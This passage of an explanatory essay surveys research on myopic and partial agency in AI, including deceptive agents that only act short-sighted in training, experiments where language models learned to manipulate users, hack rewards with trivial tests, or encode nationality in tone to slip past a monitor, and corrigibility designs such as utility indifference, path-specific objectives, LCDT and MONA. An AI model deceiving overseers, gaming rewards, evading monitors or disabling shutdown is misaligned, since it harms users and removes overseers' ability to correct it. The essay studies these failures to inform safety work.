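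Two further experiments separated this correlation from ordinary foresight. In one, the researchers replaced the copying with a method that maximised total reward over a set number of rounds. The learners cooperated only when that number was greater than one. In the other, they used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how much each action earns, and let it consider only immediate rewards. In 10 of 30 runs, the learner ended up cooperating most of the time because its estimates for the two actions stayed almost equal. This happened only when the researchers gave the learner a memory of defecting with a bad result and started it off as if it had just cooperated. Such a learner rates its actions much as an evidential agent does.

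The researchers also tested a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through one another's environments. When a learner cooperates, the next learner to enter that environment gets the benefit. This restores the free riders that Ofer had overlooked. Context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training, although with 10 learners and copying after every round, up to 20% of moves were still cooperative. In the Q-learning experiments, no learner cooperated more than half the time with context swapping.

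Context swapping failed in a more realistic simulation, in which programs learned to predict which news article each user would click. Seeing an article made a user more interested in that type, and users came back more often if they liked what they saw. Population-based training made the programs accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one of the ten types of user was left. Among programs more than 60% accurate, those with population-based training had changed their users more than equally accurate programs without it. Context swapping made little difference to this. The researchers think it doesn't suit this simulation because the environments diverge and call for different behaviour.

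The simulation is crude, and its designers built in the effects that change the users. But it shows that selection among learners can strengthen such effects even when each learner's own training ignores them. A company would be doing a similar selection by hand if it ran several versions of a recommender for a month each, on separate groups of users, and kept the one with the most clicks.

### Agents that only look myopic

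The free-rider argument is about which behaviour training rewards. Hubinger replied that a full agent could show the same behaviour. It might care about the future but discount it steeply, or it might be deceptive, giving short-sighted answers during training so that training doesn't change its long-term goals. A deceptive agent would never spoil Monday's sentence while it was being scored, so the penalty in the first step of the argument would never apply to it.

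Hubinger also suspected that full agents may be simpler than partial ones. Partial agency is mathematically strange, and many learning methods favour simple solutions. Demski accepted this but thought one could set it aside by considering a learner's long-run behaviour. If training penalises manipulation, manipulators will eventually lose, even if they are simple enough to be common at first.

Demski's argument relies on a network having many parts that compete for credit. He noted that it is weaker for an inner optimiser, a part of the network that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. Free-riding parts take over when they can exploit an easy question as well as the part that made it easy. Few can do so when that part is carrying out an intelligent plan they have no information about.

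Wei Dai worried that a system might tamper with its recorded score, because a system that aims to give accurate answers and one that aims to make the computer's memory record a low error can give the same good answers throughout training. They behave differently only when they are able to overwrite the memory. Hubinger said he would be very surprised to see this. He expects training to produce goals that are simple to state in terms of what the system observes, just as evolution gave animals an aversion to pain and no concern for spreading their DNA. Dai answered that with enough training on varied questions, a system that cared about the recorded error would outperform one with a simpler goal. Another commenter gave the reason that training data contain some wrong labels, which a system aiming for a low recorded error will reproduce and one aiming for accuracy won't.

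Shah doubted that incentives could keep a very capable system partial for long. He argued that a system with the goal of maximising something over all of history could follow the same reasoning as the researchers and notice the channels it was ignoring. Demski replied that he claimed only that we can encourage partial agency while the rules of the game stay intact, and that a sufficiently intelligent system might change them.

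### Influence on users and on later data

Newer experiments with language models show influence emerging where we would expect it from credit assignment. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) used reinforcement learning to train models to get approval, similar to a thumbs-up, from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving properly with everyone else.

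In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated audiences in three kinds of contest. As the models got better at this, their harmful behaviour increased, even though the researchers had told them to be truthful.

| Contest | Gain | Rise in harmful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Selling products | 6.3% in sales | 14.0% in deceptive marketing |
| Winning elections | 4.9% in vote share | 22.3% in disinformation, 12.5% in populist rhetoric |
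| Social media | 7.5% in engagement | 188.6% in disinformation, 16.3% in promoting harmful behaviour |

These increases are relative, so a large one may start from a small base. Learned influence can also work on an audience that took no part in the training. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), a small model that learned to persuade one language model also became more persuasive with two others.

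None of this contradicts the free-rider argument. The reward came from the people, or simulated people, whom the model had just influenced, so training credited the answer that had influenced them. A test of the argument would have to give a model the chance to sacrifice reward now to change the data it learns from later, as in the prisoner's dilemma of Krueger and colleagues.

Models do change later training data, but they needn't have learned to do so. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) studies language models that learn from text other models wrote. The quality and diversity of the text can decline from one generation to the next, and its political slant can grow, shrink or reverse, depending on the human writing in the mix. The harmful shifts are larger when the human text has a more varied vocabulary and smaller when it has more varied meanings. These changes happen even though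 no model in the chain gets any reward for what its successors write.

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), models learned from their own answers. In 489 out of 494 runs, they became more willing to go along with harmful requests. The researchers found more evidence that the answers as a whole differed from what the model would normally produce than that the procedure was picking out the worst ones. So a model's output can push its own training in a harmful direction even with little selection.

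Designers can make a learner take its effect on the data into account, but they have to specify that effect. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) describes a learner that has data only from before its deployment. Its designers specify how people will respond to each possible model, and the learner uses this with the data to estimate how well each model would do after people had responded. This fits Demski's view that feedback about actions requires a model of the world. In practice, the data also drift for unrelated reasons. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) analyses this combination. If a translation program suddenly receives shorter sentences, the sentences alone don't show whether the program caused the change.

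Engineers who want to know whether a particular example taught a system to influence its data face a similar difficulty. They usually ask how the system would have turned out without that example. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out that when a learner affects what it sees next, removing an example also changes the data that come after it, and a calculation from the recorded data misses this change. If we deleted Monday's botched sentence from the translation program's records and retrained the program on the rest, it would still learn from Tuesday's short sentence, which the user would not have written without Monday's mistake.

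## Can designers make a system ignore a channel?

A designer who wants an AI system to leave its off switch alone can't rely on training to produce this behaviour by accident. She wants the system to do its task without resisting shutdown, steering its overseers or tampering with its reward, even when these would help with the task. She could penalise every kind of interference she can think of, but a capable system might find one she missed. A system with no incentive to interfere would be safer.

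Nate Soares and colleagues described the off-switch version of this problem in *Corrigibility* (2015). They wanted an agent that shuts down when asked, doesn't stop people from pressing the button, doesn't press it itself, builds only successors that also accept shutdown, and otherwise does its job.

### A bonus for shutdown

Stuart Armstrong proposed utility indifference, which compensates the agent for whatever it would lose by shutting down. Soares and colleagues examined a version of it.

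Suppose a factory robot values a day of normal operation at 10 and a day on which somebody shuts it down at 2. If p is the probability that somebody presses the button, the robot expects

10 × (1 − p) + 2 × p = 10 − 8p

When p is 50%, this comes to 6, so the robot would give up almost 4 points to disable the button. If the designer adds a bonus of 8 for shutdown, both outcomes are worth 10. The robot's expected score is then 10 whatever p is, so it won't spend anything to change p. Its work still affects its score, but the button now has a channel weight of 0.

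The bonus has to be exactly right. A bonus of 7 makes shutdown worth 9, which leaves the robot some reason to resist. If the bonus is 9, shutdown is worth 11, and the robot will press the button itself or provoke somebody into pressing it. If the robot finds a way to make normal operation worth 15, the bonus has to rise to 13. The designer therefore needs a formula that keeps the bonus equal to the difference between the value the robot expects from normal operation and the value it expects from shutdown without the bonus.

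Even an exact bonus doesn't stop the robot from disabling the button. Suppose removing the button's cable would let the robot work slightly faster, making normal operation worth 10.1. An indifferent robot loses nothing when the button stops working, so it removes the cable to gain the extra 0.1, not to avoid shutdown.

An indifferent robot also has no reason to repair a broken button. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2026), adds that utility indifference doesn't make an agent honest or ensure that its successors accept shutdown. The method is also difficult to apply in practice, because the designer needs a utility function to add the bonus to, and engineers train today's neural networks without writing one.

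### Leaving a path out of the calculation

Designers can also let the agent use some of its effects on the world and leave the others out of its calculations. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) illustrates this with an agent whose task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route gets the agent there late, for a reward of 1. The short route would earn 10, but a person is standing in the way next to a river, and the agent can push him into the water to get past.

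Its actions affect its reward along two paths:

action → route → reward

action → person's position → reward

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, use diagrams of this kind to identify which things an agent might benefit from controlling. An agent can have a reason to control something only if arrows lead from its action through that thing to its reward. Here the arrows lead through the person's position, so the agent has a reason to move him.

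A path-specific objective deletes the causal arrow from the agent's action to the person's position. The agent then scores each plan as if it had no effect on where the person will be.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Reward of 1 | Reward of 1 |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward of 10 |
| Barge | The person falls in | Nothing happens |

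An ordinary agent barges the person off the path, takes the short way and gets 10. An agent with the path-specific objective calculates as if barging him would leave him on the path, so it expects no benefit from barging and takes the long way. If he falls in for some other reason, it takes the short way. It responds to where he is but never moves him in order to get the ice cream.

Penalising the agent for barging would work just as well in this example. Farquhar and colleagues designed their method for things they call "delicate", meaning that it's hard to specify what we want for them and easy to do harm by influencing them deliberately. A person's political beliefs are an example. Few people would trust a company to specify which beliefs its recommender system should encourage, but many would agree that the system shouldn't manipulate beliefs to get clicks. A reward mechanism can be delicate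 too. One existing method, which they treat as a special case of their own, has the agent judge its plans by its present reward function, so that it gains nothing by planning to overwrite the function.

The designer has to decide how the delicate state would change if the system weren't trying to influence it. She can simulate what would happen under a default policy she trusts, use a rule for how the state usually changes, or assume that it stays the same. When a plan has more than one step, experiments alone generally can't isolate the effect along a single causal path, so she also needs a simulator or extra assumptions.

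Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender. They treated users' interests as delicate but allowed the programs to earn users' loyalty. All three ways of setting the default slowed the change in users' interests without noticeably reducing accuracy or affecting loyalty. But the interests still changed. They changed somewhat even when a program picked articles at random, because people in this simulation become more interested in whatever they see.

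The main objection to path-specific objectives is that they remove the agent's reason to influence something, but the agent may influence it anyway. If the articles that interest a user most also radicalise him, an accurate recommender will radicalise him without any incentive to do so. Similarly, if the ice-cream agent has a bicycle route that earns 1.1 and knocks the person into the river, it will take that route, just as the robot removed the cable. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the method is safe only for things that are stable, meaning that behaviour not aimed at them is unlikely to damage them. They know of no general way to prove that something is stable.

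### Assuming that nobody responds

LCDT, a variant of causal decision theory that Adam Shimi and Evan Hubinger proposed in 2021, deletes a different set of arrows. An LCDT agent assumes that its decision can't influence other agents' decisions or its own later ones.

LCDT removes the factory robot's reason to manipulate its overseer but not its reason to disconnect the shutdown button. Suppose the robot follows LCDT, has no shutdown bonus and expects the overseer to press the button with a probability of 50%. It expects to gain nothing by lying to him or pleading with him, because it assumes the probability will be 50% whatever it says. But the button's cable isn't an agent, so the robot still takes into account what happens if it cuts the cable. The overseer's decision would then no longer matter, and the robot would expect 10 instead of 6.

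It also makes the agent bad at dealing with people. In the chess example, an LCDT agent will attack if it considers Black's two answers equally likely, because it doesn't expect its move to affect which one Black chooses. A competent opponent will then choose the better answer, and White gets 40% instead of the 50% it could have had.

Shimi and Hubinger intended LCDT for systems that simulate human reasoning, not ones that play against people. But such a simulation may itself contain agents. An LCDT agent building it would assume that its changes to the rest of the simulation couldn't affect what the simulated people did, or even whether they existed. One critic accepted that LCDT removes the incentives it was meant to remove but expected it to be too broken to do anything useful. Its supporters reply that it at least reduces the problem of defining myopia to that of defining an agent. That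 problem is still hard, since the designer has to tell the system which things around it are agents.

### Approval in place of the future

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", changes how a system learns instead of how it calculates. The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way the designer wouldn't want, through steps that work only in combination.

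In ordinary reinforcement learning, training strengthens an action if it leads to a high total of

reward now + all later rewards

Under MONA, training uses

reward now + the overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later, made without seeing what the action leads to. Later rewards have a weight of 0, so the agent can learn to plan ahead only in ways that the overseer already considers useful.

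In the first of three test environments, a language model gets a programming problem, writes ten tests for a solution, and then writes the solution. Another model checks that the tests are correct but not that they're thorough. The reward for the tests counts a tenth as much as the reward for passing them. Suppose the first model's code would pass 60% of a thorough set of tests and all of a trivial set.

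| Tests | Reward for the tests | Reward for the code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Trivial | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

Ordinary training uses the total reward, so the model learns to write trivial tests. MONA scores the tests only by their own reward, which is 0.1 whether or not they are trivial, so the training doesn't favour trivial tests.

Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash ten times with ordinary training and ten times with MONA, using the same rewards. The model was already good at these programming problems, so they told it to act as a bad programmer to give it something to learn. With ordinary training, the model wrote trivial tests and got a higher measured reward. The model trained with MONA got a lower measured reward, but its solutions did better on good tests that neither model had seen.

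In the second environment, the model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it based only on the rewritten text. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality in that text. The researchers invented the data so that the applicant's finances predict the supposedly correct decision 70% of the time and nationality predicts it every time.

With ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The model encoded nationality in its tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably but the same finances as leaving "very little disposable income" when the applicant was English. When the researchers switched the nationalities and changed nothing else, the model's score fell sharply. The model trained with MONA got roughly the best score possible without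 nationality, and the switch made no difference.

In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so it rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The results were much the same. The researchers think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training. The experiment therefore shows what happens when later rewards stop influencing earlier steps, but it provides little evidence of how much the overseer's approval contributes.

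In the third environment, Camera Dropbox, an agent pushes boxes into a hole on a small grid. The agent earns 1 point per box and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, so the agent should get only one box in. An agent that looks far enough ahead blocks the camera with one box, then pushes both boxes into the hole. A one-step agent with good approval pushes in a single box, as intended. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task at all, but it still did the task without blocking the camera over a range of horizons.

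They also built a fourth environment, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this, and some hid signals in their opening bids, but they always went back to competing, as they did under MONA. Because ordinary training produced no lasting collusion, the experiment couldn't show whether MONA prevents it. The researchers blame the training set-up and left the experiment out of their main results.

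### Where the approval comes from

The overseer could estimate an action's value by letting a second model finish the task and scoring the result. When Farquhar and colleagues tried this with the loans, using a copy of the model that training didn't change, the hack returned. The model being trained learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, the copy responded to that tone, and the resulting score counted as approval. Approval therefore has to depend on whether the overseer thinks a plan is good, not on how the plan turns out.

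Consulting better forecasters can also make the overseer's approval depend on consequences again. If the overseer opened a prediction market on whether each loan decision would score well, a trader might notice the hidden nationality and correctly bet on a high score. The overseer would then unknowingly approve of the hack.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, examined what happens when approval comes from a trained model. He first confirmed the original contrast using data released by the MONA team. A neural network with ordinary training blocked the camera and hacked the reward 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA and perfect approval, it never hacked the reward and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

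Heath then trained one model to predict whether an action would lead to intended behaviour and another to predict whether it would lead to hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as approval. In his best run, the agent never hacked the reward, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time and mostly failed at the task. He had trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. An agent that can't push a box into a hole can't hack the reward either, so this result doesn't show whether learned approval would stay safe with full training. The 91.5% and 0% figures come from the original team's runs, so they aren't an independent replication.

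### What MONA costs

MONA almost always produces less measured reward than ordinary training, because it doesn't optimise the total. How much real performance is lost depends on the overseer. If she knew the true future value of every action, MONA would produce the best possible policy. If she only knows how well an expert would do from each point onwards, the agent will do at least as well as the expert.

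Suppose a taxi's overseer can estimate how long an expert driver would need to finish the trip from each junction. An agent that always takes the turn with the shortest estimated time remaining will arrive no later, on average, than the expert. It may do better, because it checks every turn against the overseer's estimates, while the expert might drive by habit. But it won't discover a shortcut that looks like a mistake to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, which an agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned. The move baffled top players but turned out to be brilliant.

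The method also can't prevent a hack that takes one step. In the programming environment, the model can write code that recognises the expected tests and prints the right answers. The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the action she is judging. Designers can shorten the steps so that less can go wrong in each one, but this may limit what the agent can do.

A short horizon doesn't completely rule out long hacks, because an action might earn approval for good reasons and also happen to set up a hack that takes only one more step. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for hacks. They don't recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, whose hacks people could usually still detect and correct. They present it as preparation for systems whose plans nobody can check.

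### No preference about when to shut down

Elliott Thornley uses his argument about incomplete preferences to propose agents that have preferences only between courses of events of the same length, where the length is the time until shutdown. Such an agent prefers making $10 before a Friday shutdown to making $9 before a Friday shutdown. It has no preference between either of these and making $4 before a Monday shutdown. Adding a dollar to one side doesn't create a preference, as with the egg and the wedding album.

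The agent rarely knows when it will shut down, so it needs a way to choose between plans despite that uncertainty. Suppose somebody may press the shutdown button on Monday, and otherwise the agent runs until Friday.

| Plan | Earnings if it stops on Monday | Earnings if it stops on Friday | Chance of stopping on Monday | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | $4 | $10 | 50% | $7.00 |
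| Spend $1 on blocking it | $3 | $9 | 1% | $8.94 |
| Take the button's battery | $3 | $10.50 | 1% | $10.43 |

An agent that maximises its average earnings would prefer to block the button. Thornley's agent instead compares the earnings for each possible shutdown day separately. Leaving the button alone earns more whichever day the agent shuts down ($4 rather than $3, or $10 rather than $9), so the agent rejects the plan to block it. Thornley calls this relation timestep dominance. The agent therefore never accepts lower earnings merely to change when it shuts down.

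The battery is a harder case because neither taking it nor leaving it dominates the other. Taking it costs the agent a dollar if shutdown comes on Monday but earns the agent an extra 50 cents if shutdown comes on Friday. Thornley and a co-author suggest that the agent should then maximise its expected utility. An agent that cares only about money would take the battery, which lowers the chance of a Monday shutdown to 1%.

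Max Harms, who works on corrigibility at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects such cases to be very common and thinks almost every way of deciding them would be catastrophic. He also worries about what the agent might build. In his example, writing another agent of Thornley's kind takes 99,000 keystrokes, and writing a simple agent that just makes paperclips takes 55,000. An agent in a hurry writes the simple one on an unsecured server, and pressing the original agent's button then achieves little.

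Thornley replies that his agent wouldn't give anything up to hide any of this, because hiding would leave it worse off no matter when the shutdown comes. So people would have a chance to notice the second agent. He adds that his proposal doesn't fix the agent's preferences between courses of equal length, so designers could also train it to prefer the ones in which it helps people correct it. Harms doubts that an agent which merely doesn't resist shutdown would be safe, since it might burn down a forest for fuel without considering the shutdown button.

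### Putting deference first

Nayebi gives the agent reasons to protect the button. His agent has five separate utilities, in order of importance:

1. Waiting for a person's approval before acting.
2. Keeping the off switch working.
3. Telling the truth.
4. Avoiding changes that would be hard to reverse.
5. Doing the task.

Each utility has a weight, and the weights differ by enough that no gain from the task can make up for a loss on something more important. Suppose the factory robot's task has a weight of 1 and keeping the switch working has a weight of 100. Removing the cable still adds 0.1 to the robot's total through the task. But it also lowers the switch utility from 0 to −1, which subtracts 100 from the total, so the robot leaves the cable in place.

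Nayebi proves that in a single round of a simplified off-switch game, an agent that maximises this combination waits for approval, keeps the switch working and tells the truth. If the agent has learned the utilities imperfectly or plans badly, its chance of failing to do any one of these is at most proportional to the size of its errors. He extends the guarantee to many rounds and to agents that build other agents.

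The proofs assume a formal description of the agent's world, in which every sentence the agent can say is either true or false. An agent in a real factory would have to learn what counts as a working switch or an honest statement. Nayebi also shows that an agent can accept every correction and still do harm if the people supervising it approve the wrong things.

He contrasts his design with training methods that merge all norms into one score. But the agent in his proof still maximises a single number, the weighted sum of its five utilities, with the same weights for every decision. It is therefore a full agent with respect to that sum, which includes the button, and partial only with respect to the task. Including the button is an advantage here, because an agent that ignores the button won't look after it.

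Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, take this further and make deference the only goal. Their agent would aim to give a particular person, its principal, as much power as possible to understand, correct and control it. It would start or stop a task because the principal had asked it to. They conjecture that a nearly corrigible agent would become more corrigible, because it would help its principal find and fix its remaining flaws.

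Potham and Harms describe experiments that might test this but report no results. Their agent would use every available channel to increase its principal's control, so a mistake in how it understood "control" could be as dangerous as a mistake in any other goal. Designs that ignore a channel at least don't require anyone to specify what should happen in that channel.

### Will the agent stay partial?

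MONA changes the incentives in training, but Demski has argued that agents need not inherit the indifference of the process that selects them. Evolution does not look ahead, yet it produced people who save for retirement. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limit, noting that language models can write coherent paragraphs even though their early training only rewards predicting the next word. If developers succeed in giving a model a lasting character, it might attempt a multi-step hack that its training never encouraged.

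An agent that can modify itself might also remove its own partiality. Whether it has a reason to do so depends on the kind of partiality. The impatient saver, who wants her future self to wait for the $15, has a good reason to lock her money away. An agent that gives later rewards no weight has no such reason, because the benefits of changing itself would all come later.

The indifferent factory robot neither gains nor loses anything by deleting its shutdown routine. If somebody offers it new software that makes normal operation worth 10.1 but omits the routine, it will install the software. Nayebi tries to prevent this by penalising the agent for any action that changes its own utilities or their weights.

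A myopic agent might also stop behaving myopically without any change to its code. Suppose that, like the consultant, it can write notes that cost it 1 point today and add 5 points to tomorrow's score. The notes look like a waste, but the same program also made yesterday's decision. If the agent reasons as evidential decision theory recommends, writing notes today is evidence that it wrote some yesterday. Let c be the amount by which writing today raises the probability that it wrote notes yesterday. Writing then changes its expected score for today by

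5c − 1

If c is above 20%, this is positive and the agent writes notes every day, as if it had made a deal with itself on other days. An evidential agent stops writing once it sees whether yesterday's notes are there, but an updateless agent continues.

Demski thought that a myopic agent could avoid such deals only if its decision theory didn't cooperate with copies of itself in the prisoner's dilemma. LCDT meets this condition because an LCDT agent assumes it can't influence its decisions on other days.

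Hubinger came to think that even perfect myopia wouldn't be enough, and that it also matters what the agent's objective is about. For example, a translation program's objective might cover only the current sentence. If that objective is about the world, such as whether the reader ends up satisfied, the program has a reason to influence the reader. If it is about the program's own experience, such as receiving a high score, the program might gather computers and run simulations of itself receiving high scores. Hubinger wanted the objective to be about the output alone, so that the program would aim to produce an accurate translation without considering what happened afterwards.

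Another researcher added that "output" has to mean the mathematical result of the program's code, not the contents of a memory chip. A program whose objective depended on the chip's contents would again have an objective about the world, and might try to protect the chip.

Demski liked this idea but objected that any goal about the world can be rewritten as a goal about outputs. Someone could work out that the robot should expect 10 from the output "keep the cable" and 10.1 from "remove the cable", write these numbers in a table, and tell the robot to produce the output with the higher number. The robot's objective would then mention only outputs, but the robot would still remove the cable.

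He suggested that Hubinger must mean an objective simple enough to exclude such tables. Hubinger had considered saying so, but decided that simplicity wasn't quite the right measure. Hubinger wanted an objective that depends on the output directly rather than through its consequences.

We can test whether a score depends on an action's consequences by changing the consequences and checking whether the score has to change. If an electrician moves the robot's power supply so that removing the cable now stops the robot, somebody has to recalculate the table, because its numbers depend on what removing the cable does. A translation's accuracy, by contrast, doesn't depend on how its readers react. MONA's approval scores do depend on consequences, since the overseer would change them if she learned that an action had different effects. But they depend only on the consequences she predicts.
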